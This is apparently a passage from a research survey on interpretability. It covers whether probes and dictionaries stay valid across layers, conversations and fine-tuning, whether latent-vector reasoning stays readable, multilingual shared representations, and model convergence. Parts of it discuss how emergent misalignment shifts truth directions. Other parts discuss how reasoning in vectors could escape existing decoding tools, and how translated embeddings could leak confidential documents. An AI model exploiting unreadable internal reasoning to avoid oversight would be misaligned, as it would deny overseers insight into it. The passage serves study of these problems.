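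*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of tiling from a second solution. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch of the curve, so the number of features depends on how finely the dictionary divides it, much as in feature splitting. In the second solution, a small group of features spans the space that contains the whole curve.

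Gurnee and colleagues regard the list of features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but say the list carries a "complexity tax". The attention head's comparison can be described geometrically as a single rotation, whereas describing it with features takes a large table of interactions between every range of counts and every range of widths. The formula for the helix is similarly compact, using nine functions to describe a hundred numbers.

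The formula is more compact but harder to discover. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they did not know which quantities to look for. They later found the curve through the features. A formula may also be incomplete, as the helix was for multiplication. Once researchers know the quantity, though, it can be easy to put its value into English. For example, "about 50 characters into the line" is a good translation of a point on the curve, even though the point has no parts corresponding to those words.

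### Good outputs from disorganised internals

Both kinds of description assume that the network is fairly orderly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest that it may not be. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that standard training tends to split a single concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts, and that these pieces interfere with things they should not affect. In an image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. A translator would then need several entries for one concept, each with its own side effects, and could not replace them with a short formula.

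The evidence comes from very small networks that take the position of a pixel and output its colour. Each network draws one image, so researchers can display what every neuron computes as an image too. Kumar and colleagues took networks from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, including one that draws a skull, and used standard training to produce another network that draws the same skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network built its image from far more orderly parts. Changing the weights of such evolved networks also varied the underlying concepts in the image much more cleanly than changing the weights of conventionally trained ones.

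This shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it is weak evidence about language models. Kumar and colleagues describe the comparison with large models as an analogy, and do not claim that every network trained this way must be disorganised. Reusable parts would also help a network that draws only one skull much less than one that must predict text on every subject.

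Llama 3.1 8B provides mixed evidence on addition, the example Kumar and colleagues use. The same 28 neurons serve ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, which is the opposite of fracture. But Feucht and colleagues found that the model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, although it got 82 per cent of questions about months right when the interval was a year or less. Its ability to wrap round at the end of the year seems tied to months, which is closer to what Kumar and colleagues predict.

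### Curves inside a structure

A language-like system can accommodate curves more easily than disorder, because a point on a curve can be a filler in a symbolic structure. In McCoy and colleagues' formula, a filler can be any vector, so the vectors for 3 and 8 could lie on a helix. Replacing the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" with an 8 would then move the filler along the helix and leave its role unchanged. Engels and colleagues propose a compatible view, in which an activation is still a sum of many units, some of which occupy several dimensions.

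Llama seems to combine the two formats when it does calendar sums. Feucht and colleagues could replace either the starting month or the number of months to add just before the addition, each with over 95 per cent accuracy. The model therefore keeps the two inputs separate, as a structure with roles should. It then combines them using a method that depends on their positions on the number circles.

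That second step fits the language of thought less well. Logical rules work regardless of what their symbols stand for, and the form of the word "August" doesn't show how close August is to July. Addition on a circle works only because each number has the right position on it, so it gives no sensible result for "poet". A model may therefore have a symbolic structure but use some non-symbolic operations on the items that fill it.

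No study appears to have measured how much of a typical activation holds information as symbols and how much as shapes or quantities. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard they were to split into simpler ones, and the three calendar circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They could interpret few of the other high-ranking groups, and could not tell whether curved units are rare or their method had missed them. Anyone measuring this would also have to decide what counts as a unit. The character count can be described as ten dictionary features or as one curve, and the weekdays are arranged in a circle but affect the model's output as seven separate symbols.

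## Whether a vector keeps its meaning across layers, conversations and training

If a dictionary translates a direction as "plural", we need to know where that translation applies. It can work at one layer but fail at another, later in a conversation, or after the model has had more training. When it fails, it is often hard to tell whether the direction has changed its meaning or the model is representing something new.

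### The same direction at another layer

Each layer adds a vector to the activation it receives, and that vector stays there until a later layer changes it, which gives directions some stability. But a layer can remove a value by adding its opposite, and a later layer can then use the same direction for something else.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and an early layer uses the first to record whether the subject is plural. "The keys" is [1, 0] and "The key" is [−1, 0]. The next layer records the right verb form in the second number and clears the first, which gives [0, 1] and [0, −1]. A later layer uses the first number to record that the text is formal and adds [2, 0] to both, which gives [2, 1] and [2, −1]. A probe trained on the early layer treats any positive first number as plural, so it now labels both subjects plural, even though the information that distinguishes them is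 still present in the second number.

Real models also rearrange their representations from layer to layer. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a long prompt that placed "apple" and "orange" at opposite points of an arbitrary ring. At layer 6, the activations for the two words were still relatively close, as we might expect for two fruits. Around layer 26, they were almost opposite each other. A reader trained on layer 6 would learn that the two activations stand for similar things, which would be misleading at layer 26.

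Some concepts are readable only at certain layers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) could not reliably separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B until about layers 24 to 26. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained truth probes for Llama 3.3 70B on plain statements and then applied them to statements formatted as chat messages. The probes ranked true statements above false ones 92 per cent of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

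A reader trained on one layer therefore works only on that layer, unless researchers retrain it for the others or find a map that converts between them. GPT-2-XL could need 48 dictionaries, one for each layer. The logit lens has a related problem, because it applies the vocabulary of the output step to activations from much earlier layers. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the logit lens spread its probability over many tokens in the early and middle layers and concentrated it on almost a single token only at the end. The model may not settle on a token until then, or its middle layers may hold definite information in a form that the output step cannot decode.

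### Old words in new positions

Park and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone can rearrange the activations for familiar words. In one version of their task, they placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. They then moved at random from each word to a neighbouring one and gave the model the resulting list. The prompt never describes the grid, but a model that infers the grid from the list can predict which words may come next.

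The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid. To measure the fit, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and the sum covers all pairs of neighbours on the grid. Suppose three words in a row have activations that are single numbers: 0, 4 and 1. The energy is (0 − 4)² + (4 − 1)² = 25. If the model moves the activations to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 2. It would fall to zero if the model gave every word the same activation, but this never happened in the experiments. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not explain the improvement.

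The days of the week were a harder test, because models already arrange them in a circle. Park and colleagues placed the days in a shuffled order on a new ring. The two directions with the most variation still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. A translator that knew only the ordinary circle would therefore still identify Tuesday correctly, but would miss the relation that determined the next word.

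*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports the same kind of rearrangement in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B.

But the same paper found that even models with the new arrangement often could not flexibly apply what they had learned from the list, and that the arrangement sometimes appeared early and then deteriorated.

### Falsehoods that score as facts

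Lampinen and colleagues looked for changes in something more consequential, the direction that separates true answers from false ones. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", added each possible answer in turn, and saved Gemma's activation for the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to tell which answers were true. Their main measure compares the probe's scores φ for the true answer a⁺ and the false answer a⁻ to each question q:

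margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If a probe gives the true answer to a question a score of 2 and the false answer a score of −1, the question contributes 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, the question contributes −2, because the probe now scores the false answer higher than the true one.

In the first experiment, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After this and two examples, the scores for general science questions flipped, and so did a direction for ethical and unethical answers. The probe may have detected the expected answer, which is normally also the true one. For the remaining experiments, the researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that did not flip.

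They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The scores for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the scores for questions about the conversation's topic flipped. Gemma's answers changed as well. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret, because a language model's true answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is debatable.

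A conversation Gemma produced had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less, even one in which a language model with Gemma's name became conscious. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level to begin with, so the researchers could not test it on the longer conversations.

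### A changed code or a changed role

One explanation is that the code changed, so the direction no longer represents truth. Another is that the code stayed the same but the model came to represent something different, such as what a believer in chakras would accept.

The general questions favour the second explanation. If the direction had reversed its meaning, the probe should also have misclassified facts about sound and space, but it still classified these correctly in the same conversation. A code could change for a single topic, but then it should not change back whenever the model switches sides in an argument. Lampinen and colleagues also think that role-playing fits their results better than a change in the model's beliefs.

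Their steering experiment is harder to reconcile with a stable code. They found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Steering along it still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but made it less likely after the chakras conversation. This direction came from the token before the answer, so it is not the one whose scores had flipped, but the result shows that a vector's effect can depend on what came before.

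Role-playing alone may not reverse a truth probe's output either. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures, and tested false statements that each character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. When the researchers assigned the role through instructions or biographical examples, the model's statements changed but the probe's scores changed little. The probe scored beliefs of the period as somewhat closer to true than other falsehoods on the same topics, but still as false.

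The two papers used different models, probes and kinds of role. Gemma had also apparently generated the unusual claims itself over several turns of conversation, which may commit a model more strongly than an instruction to be Darwin. Placing the statements in the model's own turn did not substantially change the Llama results, so placement alone probably does not explain the difference.

Steering the flipped direction would help to separate the two explanations. After the chakras conversation, researchers could push the activation for a false claim towards the side that originally meant "false", then ask a question whose answer depends on the claim. The model should rely on the claim less if the direction has kept its original meaning, and more if that meaning has reversed. The same push on a general fact would show whether any reversal was limited to the conversation's topic.

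Researchers could also train two new probes on activations from such conversations, one for what is true and one for what the character would accept, and test both on a conversation about another subject. If the truth probe succeeded along a new direction, the model would still represent what is true. There is some evidence that models can represent the two separately. In Llama, the direction that distinguished a character's false beliefs from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

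### What fine-tuning moves

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights that produce the activations, so a probe trained on the original model may no longer fit. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this for the truth direction by training a new probe on each fine-tuned model and comparing it with the original probe.

They compared three kinds of fine-tuning. The lightest used 300 questions and answers in the voice of a historical character. A more thorough method, called Open Character Training, trained the model to follow a written description of the character and then to describe itself in that role. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. To compare the models, the researchers set the average score of false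 statements to 0 and that of true ones to 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, they found:

| Fine-tuning | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The falsehoods in the first two rows are beliefs from the character's period, while the shift in the last row is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the two character methods show that a model can learn to speak in the same role with very different changes to its activations.

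The truth direction also moved. Its cosine with the original was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 after Open Character Training. For the lightest method, it was 0.97 in one of the paper's analyses and 0.82 in another. Unrelated directions have a cosine near zero, so even at 0.40 the direction kept a good deal of its original orientation.

An old probe can remain useful after further training but miss some of the changes. The original probe detected the shift after emergent misalignment at least as strongly as the new one. After Open Character Training, both probes detected that beliefs of the period had moved towards "true", but only the new one detected that modern facts had moved towards "false". The model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before, which supports the new probe's result.

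These results concern a single direction, and fine-tuning may leave more ordinary ones, such as the direction for plural subjects, largely unchanged. Some broader patterns also survive fine-tuning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to reason without words still strongly favored one token in their last layers. This effect was much weaker in models trained from scratch for such reasoning.

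### Reasoning in vectors

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each time the model writes a token, it reduces its last-layer activation to that token and continues from there. Coconut and CODI train models to reason in vectors instead. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that these models use the last-layer activation directly as the next input. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, often six, and then answers in words.

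The two methods differ mainly in training. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps and replaces those steps with vectors one at a time. CODI trains the model to reason in writing and in vectors side by side, and trains an important activation in the vector mode to match its counterpart in the written mode. It also passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back. Neither method requires the vectors to correspond to words, so a model could in principle develop a code that no existing tool can decode.

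In late 2025, researchers tried the logit lens and patching on a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B, using three-step arithmetic problems. In one problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth, and the pattern held across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates.

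Patching confirmed that the model used these values. Accuracy didn't change when the researchers replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate result, but it fell when the average came from problems with different results. Changing the fifth vector also made the model give the answer implied by the new value more often than inserting a random vector did, though not in most cases, since the original numbers were still in the prompt. When the researchers blurred those numbers, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the vectors brought accuracy back to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the intact problem. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well.

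Here the vectors have nearly stable meanings, because a vector representing 8 in one story can replace a vector representing 8 in another. But the model learned to reason in writing at the same time, which may have kept its vectors close to words. The problems also had a fixed structure, so the researchers knew where to look.

### Larger models and other tasks

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested both methods on GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and on Llama 3.2 1B. For school arithmetic, they looked for a complete correct solution among the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at each vector. When the model's answer was right, they found one in 65 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with at most 8 per cent for solutions to other problems. But for three of the four models, these rates depended on taking some numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate was 8 to 17 per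 cent, because the vectors mostly contained the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them.

The researchers also developed a way to read a solution without knowing it in advance. If a vector seems to encode 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 in the question to a 4 should change the reading to 40. The share of solutions that passed such checks differed by at most 8 percentage points between the two model sizes with CODI, but was as much as 49 points lower on the larger model with Coconut. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but readability clearly does not depend on size alone.

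On other tasks, a reader may learn nothing from the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers without any of their reasoning vectors. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues confirmed this on one of the sets with Coconut models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell by at most one percentage point without the vectors. The final answer was already dominant at the first vector, so the models seem to have solved the puzzle while reading it and then copied the answer into the later vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also concludes that Coconut's vectors are mostly placeholders, because they lie far from the vectors for words and disturbing them has little effect.

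Chang, Bai and colleagues are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026). They trained a linear map that converts reasoning vectors into approximations of the activations at the end of written steps, and concluded that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of those steps. Their causal results are less convincing, because replacing all the vectors with those from another problem changed only 2.5 per cent of the answers, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95 per cent.

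Models that depend on their vectors may be harder to translate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the same puzzles. A four-layer model solved 96.2 per cent of them with its vectors and 16.0 per cent without. Its vectors also showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once, which a written chain of reasoning would have to list one by one.

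The largest relevant test used a model with a different design. DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing both its current words and a set of vectors from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these vectors using only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 ordinary user requests, more than 85 per cent of those tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position, so the vectors were mostly drafts of the text. One exception was a number puzzle in which the model had to write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the final text lacked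 a digit that the calculation depended on.

This is good evidence that vectors can remain readable in a large model on varied tasks, but DiffusionGemma's design makes that likely because it builds each vector as a weighted average of the vectors for words. Coconut, by contrast, feeds back the last layer's output. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training that rewards only the final result, could make a model's vectors much harder to read.

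## Whether human languages and different models share one internal code

A model that has learned both English and French could store "cat" and "chat" as one unit or as two. If it uses one, a single dictionary might cover every language the model knows. That dictionary would be far more useful if it also worked for separately trained models. There is good evidence that languages share units within a model, although English often has a special position. Between models, there is no reason to expect the vectors themselves to match, so researchers compare the relations among each model's vectors.

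### Swapping the word and the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether they could change a concept and its language separately. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, two translation prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They then patched the activation for the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

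| Layer patched | Most likely answer | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | none |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" | new language, same concept |
| 17 to 31 | "libro" | new language, new concept |

In the middle row, the patch changes only the language. At that stage, the last token already carries the output language but not yet the word to translate.

To do the reverse, the researchers patched the last token of the word being translated at a chosen layer and every later one. When they replaced the activations for the French "citron" with those for the German "Buch", the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". This worked if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, before the last token fully encoded the concept.

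Two explanations fit these results. The model might store a language-neutral concept and a separate marker for the language. Or it might store a German version of "book" and have a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages.

Dumas and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by averaging activations across languages. If the first explanation is right, the activation for a German word is roughly c + g, where c is the concept and g is the marker for German, and the activation for its Dutch equivalent is c + d. Their average is c + (g + d)/2, which leaves the concept unchanged and mixes only the language markers. If concept and language are inseparable, the model should be unable to translate the average. The researchers averaged activations for the same concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the model became more likely to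 give the correct Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Results were similar in several other models.

This is strong evidence for a shared component, at least for simple words. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which may have no counterpart in other languages to average with. The experiment also does not show whether the shared component is neutral between languages, since it could be common to all of them and still resemble English most.

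### A hub that resembles the main training language

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence's activations were more similar to those of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences. The researchers call this shared region a semantic hub, after a theory about the human brain.

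They then used the logit lens to see which language the hub resembled. When Llama 3, which learned mostly from English, processed Chinese text, the lens ranked the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, the lens ranked Chinese translations higher at some layers when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, showed no clear language in its middle layers. The lens mostly returned symbols without an obvious meaning, although translations still had similar activations.

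A shared space does not seem to need a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated. The shared space can also resemble two languages at once. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), researchers played English clips to an audio model and decoded its middle layers into words. About 53 per cent of the top words were English and 39 per cent were Chinese.

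Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with other kinds of input. When Llama 2 reached a comma in a Python list, the lens often favoured the English word "and", which does not belong in that code. They also tested Chameleon, a model that reads images, by replacing the activations for one of two colours in a picture with a vector computed from the English names of colours. At the layers where this worked best, the model reported the new colour and still named the other one correctly over 80 per cent of the time. Later layers therefore use the shared space to produce their output.

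*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers found 27 features in the parts of the computation that seemed multilingual, and 20 of them were active in all three languages. They could also change each part of the task separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

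In these replacements, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from. Only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three languages, so the shared features do not contribute equally in every language.

To see how common such features are, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends, where the model handles particular words. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

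### Choosing "water" before writing "eau"

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) conclude instead that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". English equivalents mostly did not appear first for grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

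The size of the effect depended on the model. For Mandarin, 71 per cent of words passed through English in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on the most languages of the four.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language, even when that was French or German. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the concept space belonged to no particular language.

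Some of this is compatible with the results of Dumas and colleagues. The concept of water can be separable from the language it is expressed in and still lie closer to the output vector for "water" than to the one for "eau". Schut and colleagues found evidence of such a separation themselves. When they mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in varying proportions, the models still tended to give the right city, and only the language of the answer changed, with a bias toward English.

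The steering results conflict more directly. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, and found English vectors about as effective as vectors from the language of the text. Differences in models and tasks may explain the conflict, since sentiment is broader than a topic that requires a particular word.

Anthropic proposes a middle position, in which the features are multilingual but English is the default output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which relied more on additional language-specific features. This would explain why the logit lens, which measures only the direct connection, finds English so often.

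### Three instruments and one activation

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the apparent language of an activation depends on the method used to identify it. They applied three methods to the same activations: the ordinary logit lens, the tuned lens (which first applies a learned correction for each layer), and a method that ignored output words. The third method modelled each language's activations as a cloud of points and calculated which cloud a new activation probably belonged to.

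In the later layers, the ordinary lens assigned much more probability to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the task. The ordinary lens and the clouds differed most for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, and less for Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study. So an activation can lie among Turkish activations and still decode as an English word.

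None of the three methods gives the true answer. The tuned lens is trained to predict the last layer's output, so it may show the language the model is about to write in rather than the one it is using internally. The clouds might reflect the script or how the text is split into tokens. Bayazit and colleagues therefore advise against treating any of these readings as the discovery of a single inner language.

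Patching avoids some of these problems. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another. They copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. As a control, they copied the activation from a successful run on a different sentence.

When the successful run was translating into English, both patches began to switch the output to English at layers 15 to 16. They worked equally well, so what they carried at those layers did not depend on the sentence. At layer 17, the patch from the same sentence began to do better. The change was clearer on a reading test with four possible answers, where the patch came from the same question in another language. Accuracy rose from 22 per cent with a patch at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while patches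 from other questions stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A specific language other than English was not fixed until around layer 24. These changes came in the same order in two other models.

This result suggests that at least part of the English in the middle layers is a general default, separate from the concept. But such a default would not by itself explain why an English vector for "animals" is better than a French one. The timing also differs from Llama 2, where a patch at layer 12 could already switch the answer to Italian. Qian and Scherrer used other models, and some of their comparisons involved closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, which a model may tell apart later.

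The sharing is probably incomplete as well. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined the weights that store a fact. Removing the component common to all languages made the model forget the fact in every language, while removing the part specific to one language had a more selective effect. A dictionary for the shared component would cover most of what the model knows in any language but miss the smaller, language-specific parts.

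### Why coordinates differ between models

A model uses the same weights for every language, so we can check whether its vectors for English "cat" and French "chat" are similar. To compare vectors from different models, we first have to specify how the models' coordinates correspond.

Suppose "cats" has the activation [3, 1] and a later layer multiplies it by the weights [1, 2], which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If we rotate every activation by a quarter turn, so that [x, y] becomes [−y, x], then "cats" becomes [−1, 3]. If we rotate the weights in the same way, they become [−2, 1], and the layer still computes (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 5.

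This works for any rotation R. Let h be an activation and W the table of weights that reads it. We replace h with Rh, and W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh

We also have to rotate everything the layers add to the activation. Transformers rescale activations between steps, but a rotation preserves length, and we can move any remaining adjustments into the neighbouring weights. The rotated model then gives the same output as the original for every input, but a probe or sparse autoencoder dictionary trained on the original would fail on it.

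Training starts from random weights, and little in it favours one rotation of the model's internal coordinates over another. Two training runs can therefore learn the same thing in entirely different coordinates. Neurons are a partial exception, because each one applies a non-linear function to its own number. We can reorder a layer's neurons without changing what the model does, but we generally can't rotate them into mixtures of one another.

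Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, the distance between them or the angle between them. If "cats" is [3, 1] and "dogs" is [2, 2], their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The quarter turn changes them to [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], and their dot product is still 8. For this reason, researchers compare models by testing whether their activations match after some transformation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that methods differ in which transformations they allow, such as shifts, scaling or rotations. A match under a rotation is more informative than a match under an arbitrary non-linear map, which could make almost any two models look alike.

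### The same neighbours at different distances

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. They claimed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They argued that even image and text models should become more alike as they improve, because pictures and sentences both record the same world.

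Huh and colleagues mainly measured the alignment between two models by comparing nearest neighbours. One model is given a set of pictures and the other is given their captions, and the items closest to each item are listed for each model. Suppose the three pictures closest to a picture of a cat show a dog, a lion and a fox, while the three captions closest to the cat's caption are about a dog, a lion and a sofa. Two of the three neighbours match, so this item scores 2/3. The alignment is the average score over all items. Rotating either model's representations does not affect the score, because each item keeps the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased with the models' capability.

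They also suggested what the models converge to. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, the dot product of two events' vectors should equal their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each happens 1 per cent of the time and both happen together 0.1 per cent of the time, they coincide ten times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. PMI is zero for unrelated events. Any system that learns these values correctly will have the same dot products, whatever its coordinates.

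*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that different kinds of models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that this explanation treats the underlying reality as a set of events with probabilities, which is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it.

Other critics question the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity scores can rise with a model's size for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report a summary such as the best match. More layers give more chances to find a high score, and a 30-layer model compared with a 40-layer model gives 1,200. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures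 no longer matched their captions, recomputed the scores, and used the results as a baseline.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, measures of overall geometry mostly stopped increasing with model size, including one that looks for the best rotation of one model onto the other. Measures based on neighbours still increased. But even among close neighbours, the models agreed only on which items were near each other, not on how near they were. They may be converging on something like a thesaurus, which lists related words but not how closely they are related.

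*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that part of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. It suggests that showing two models represent the same thing would require looking at how they use their activations in a task. The earlier experiments with probes support this, since a probe can read a property from a model that never uses it.

Training data can also make models' representations differ. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. It then aligned the models' English representations and compared the positions of concepts left out of the alignment, such as "wedding dress". In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed more from English-only models than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other. The same English concept could move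 towards opposite ends of a semantic contrast, depending on the second language. An English concept may therefore have slightly different associations in different models, even after the best available alignment.

### Translating vectors without a dictionary

If two models arrange the same meanings in similar patterns, it might be possible to match the patterns without knowing any of the meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues tried this with embeddings, which are vectors that a model produces for whole texts, often for search engines. Their method, vec2vec, learns from one collection of embeddings from each model, with no text known to be in both.

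An adapter converts an embedding x from the first model into a common format, a shared network T processes it, and a second adapter converts the result into the format of the other model. If A₁ is the first model's input adapter and B₁ and B₂ are the two output adapters, then

translation: F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

reconstruction: R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x)))

Training combines several losses. The reconstruction R₁(x) should equal x, so that the common format does not lose information. Translating to the other model and back should also return x, which is called cycle consistency. Cycle consistency does not ensure that the translation is correct, because a translator that turned every text about cats into one about cars, and then turned it back, would satisfy it. An adversarial loss therefore trains a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translator to make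 them hard to distinguish. A further loss penalises changes in the similarities between texts, so that related texts remain related after translation.

For the best pairs of models, Jha and colleagues report a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 between the translated embeddings and the second model's actual embeddings. In some cases, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error. A thief who stole embeddings of confidential documents could therefore translate them into the format of a familiar model and infer what the documents are about.

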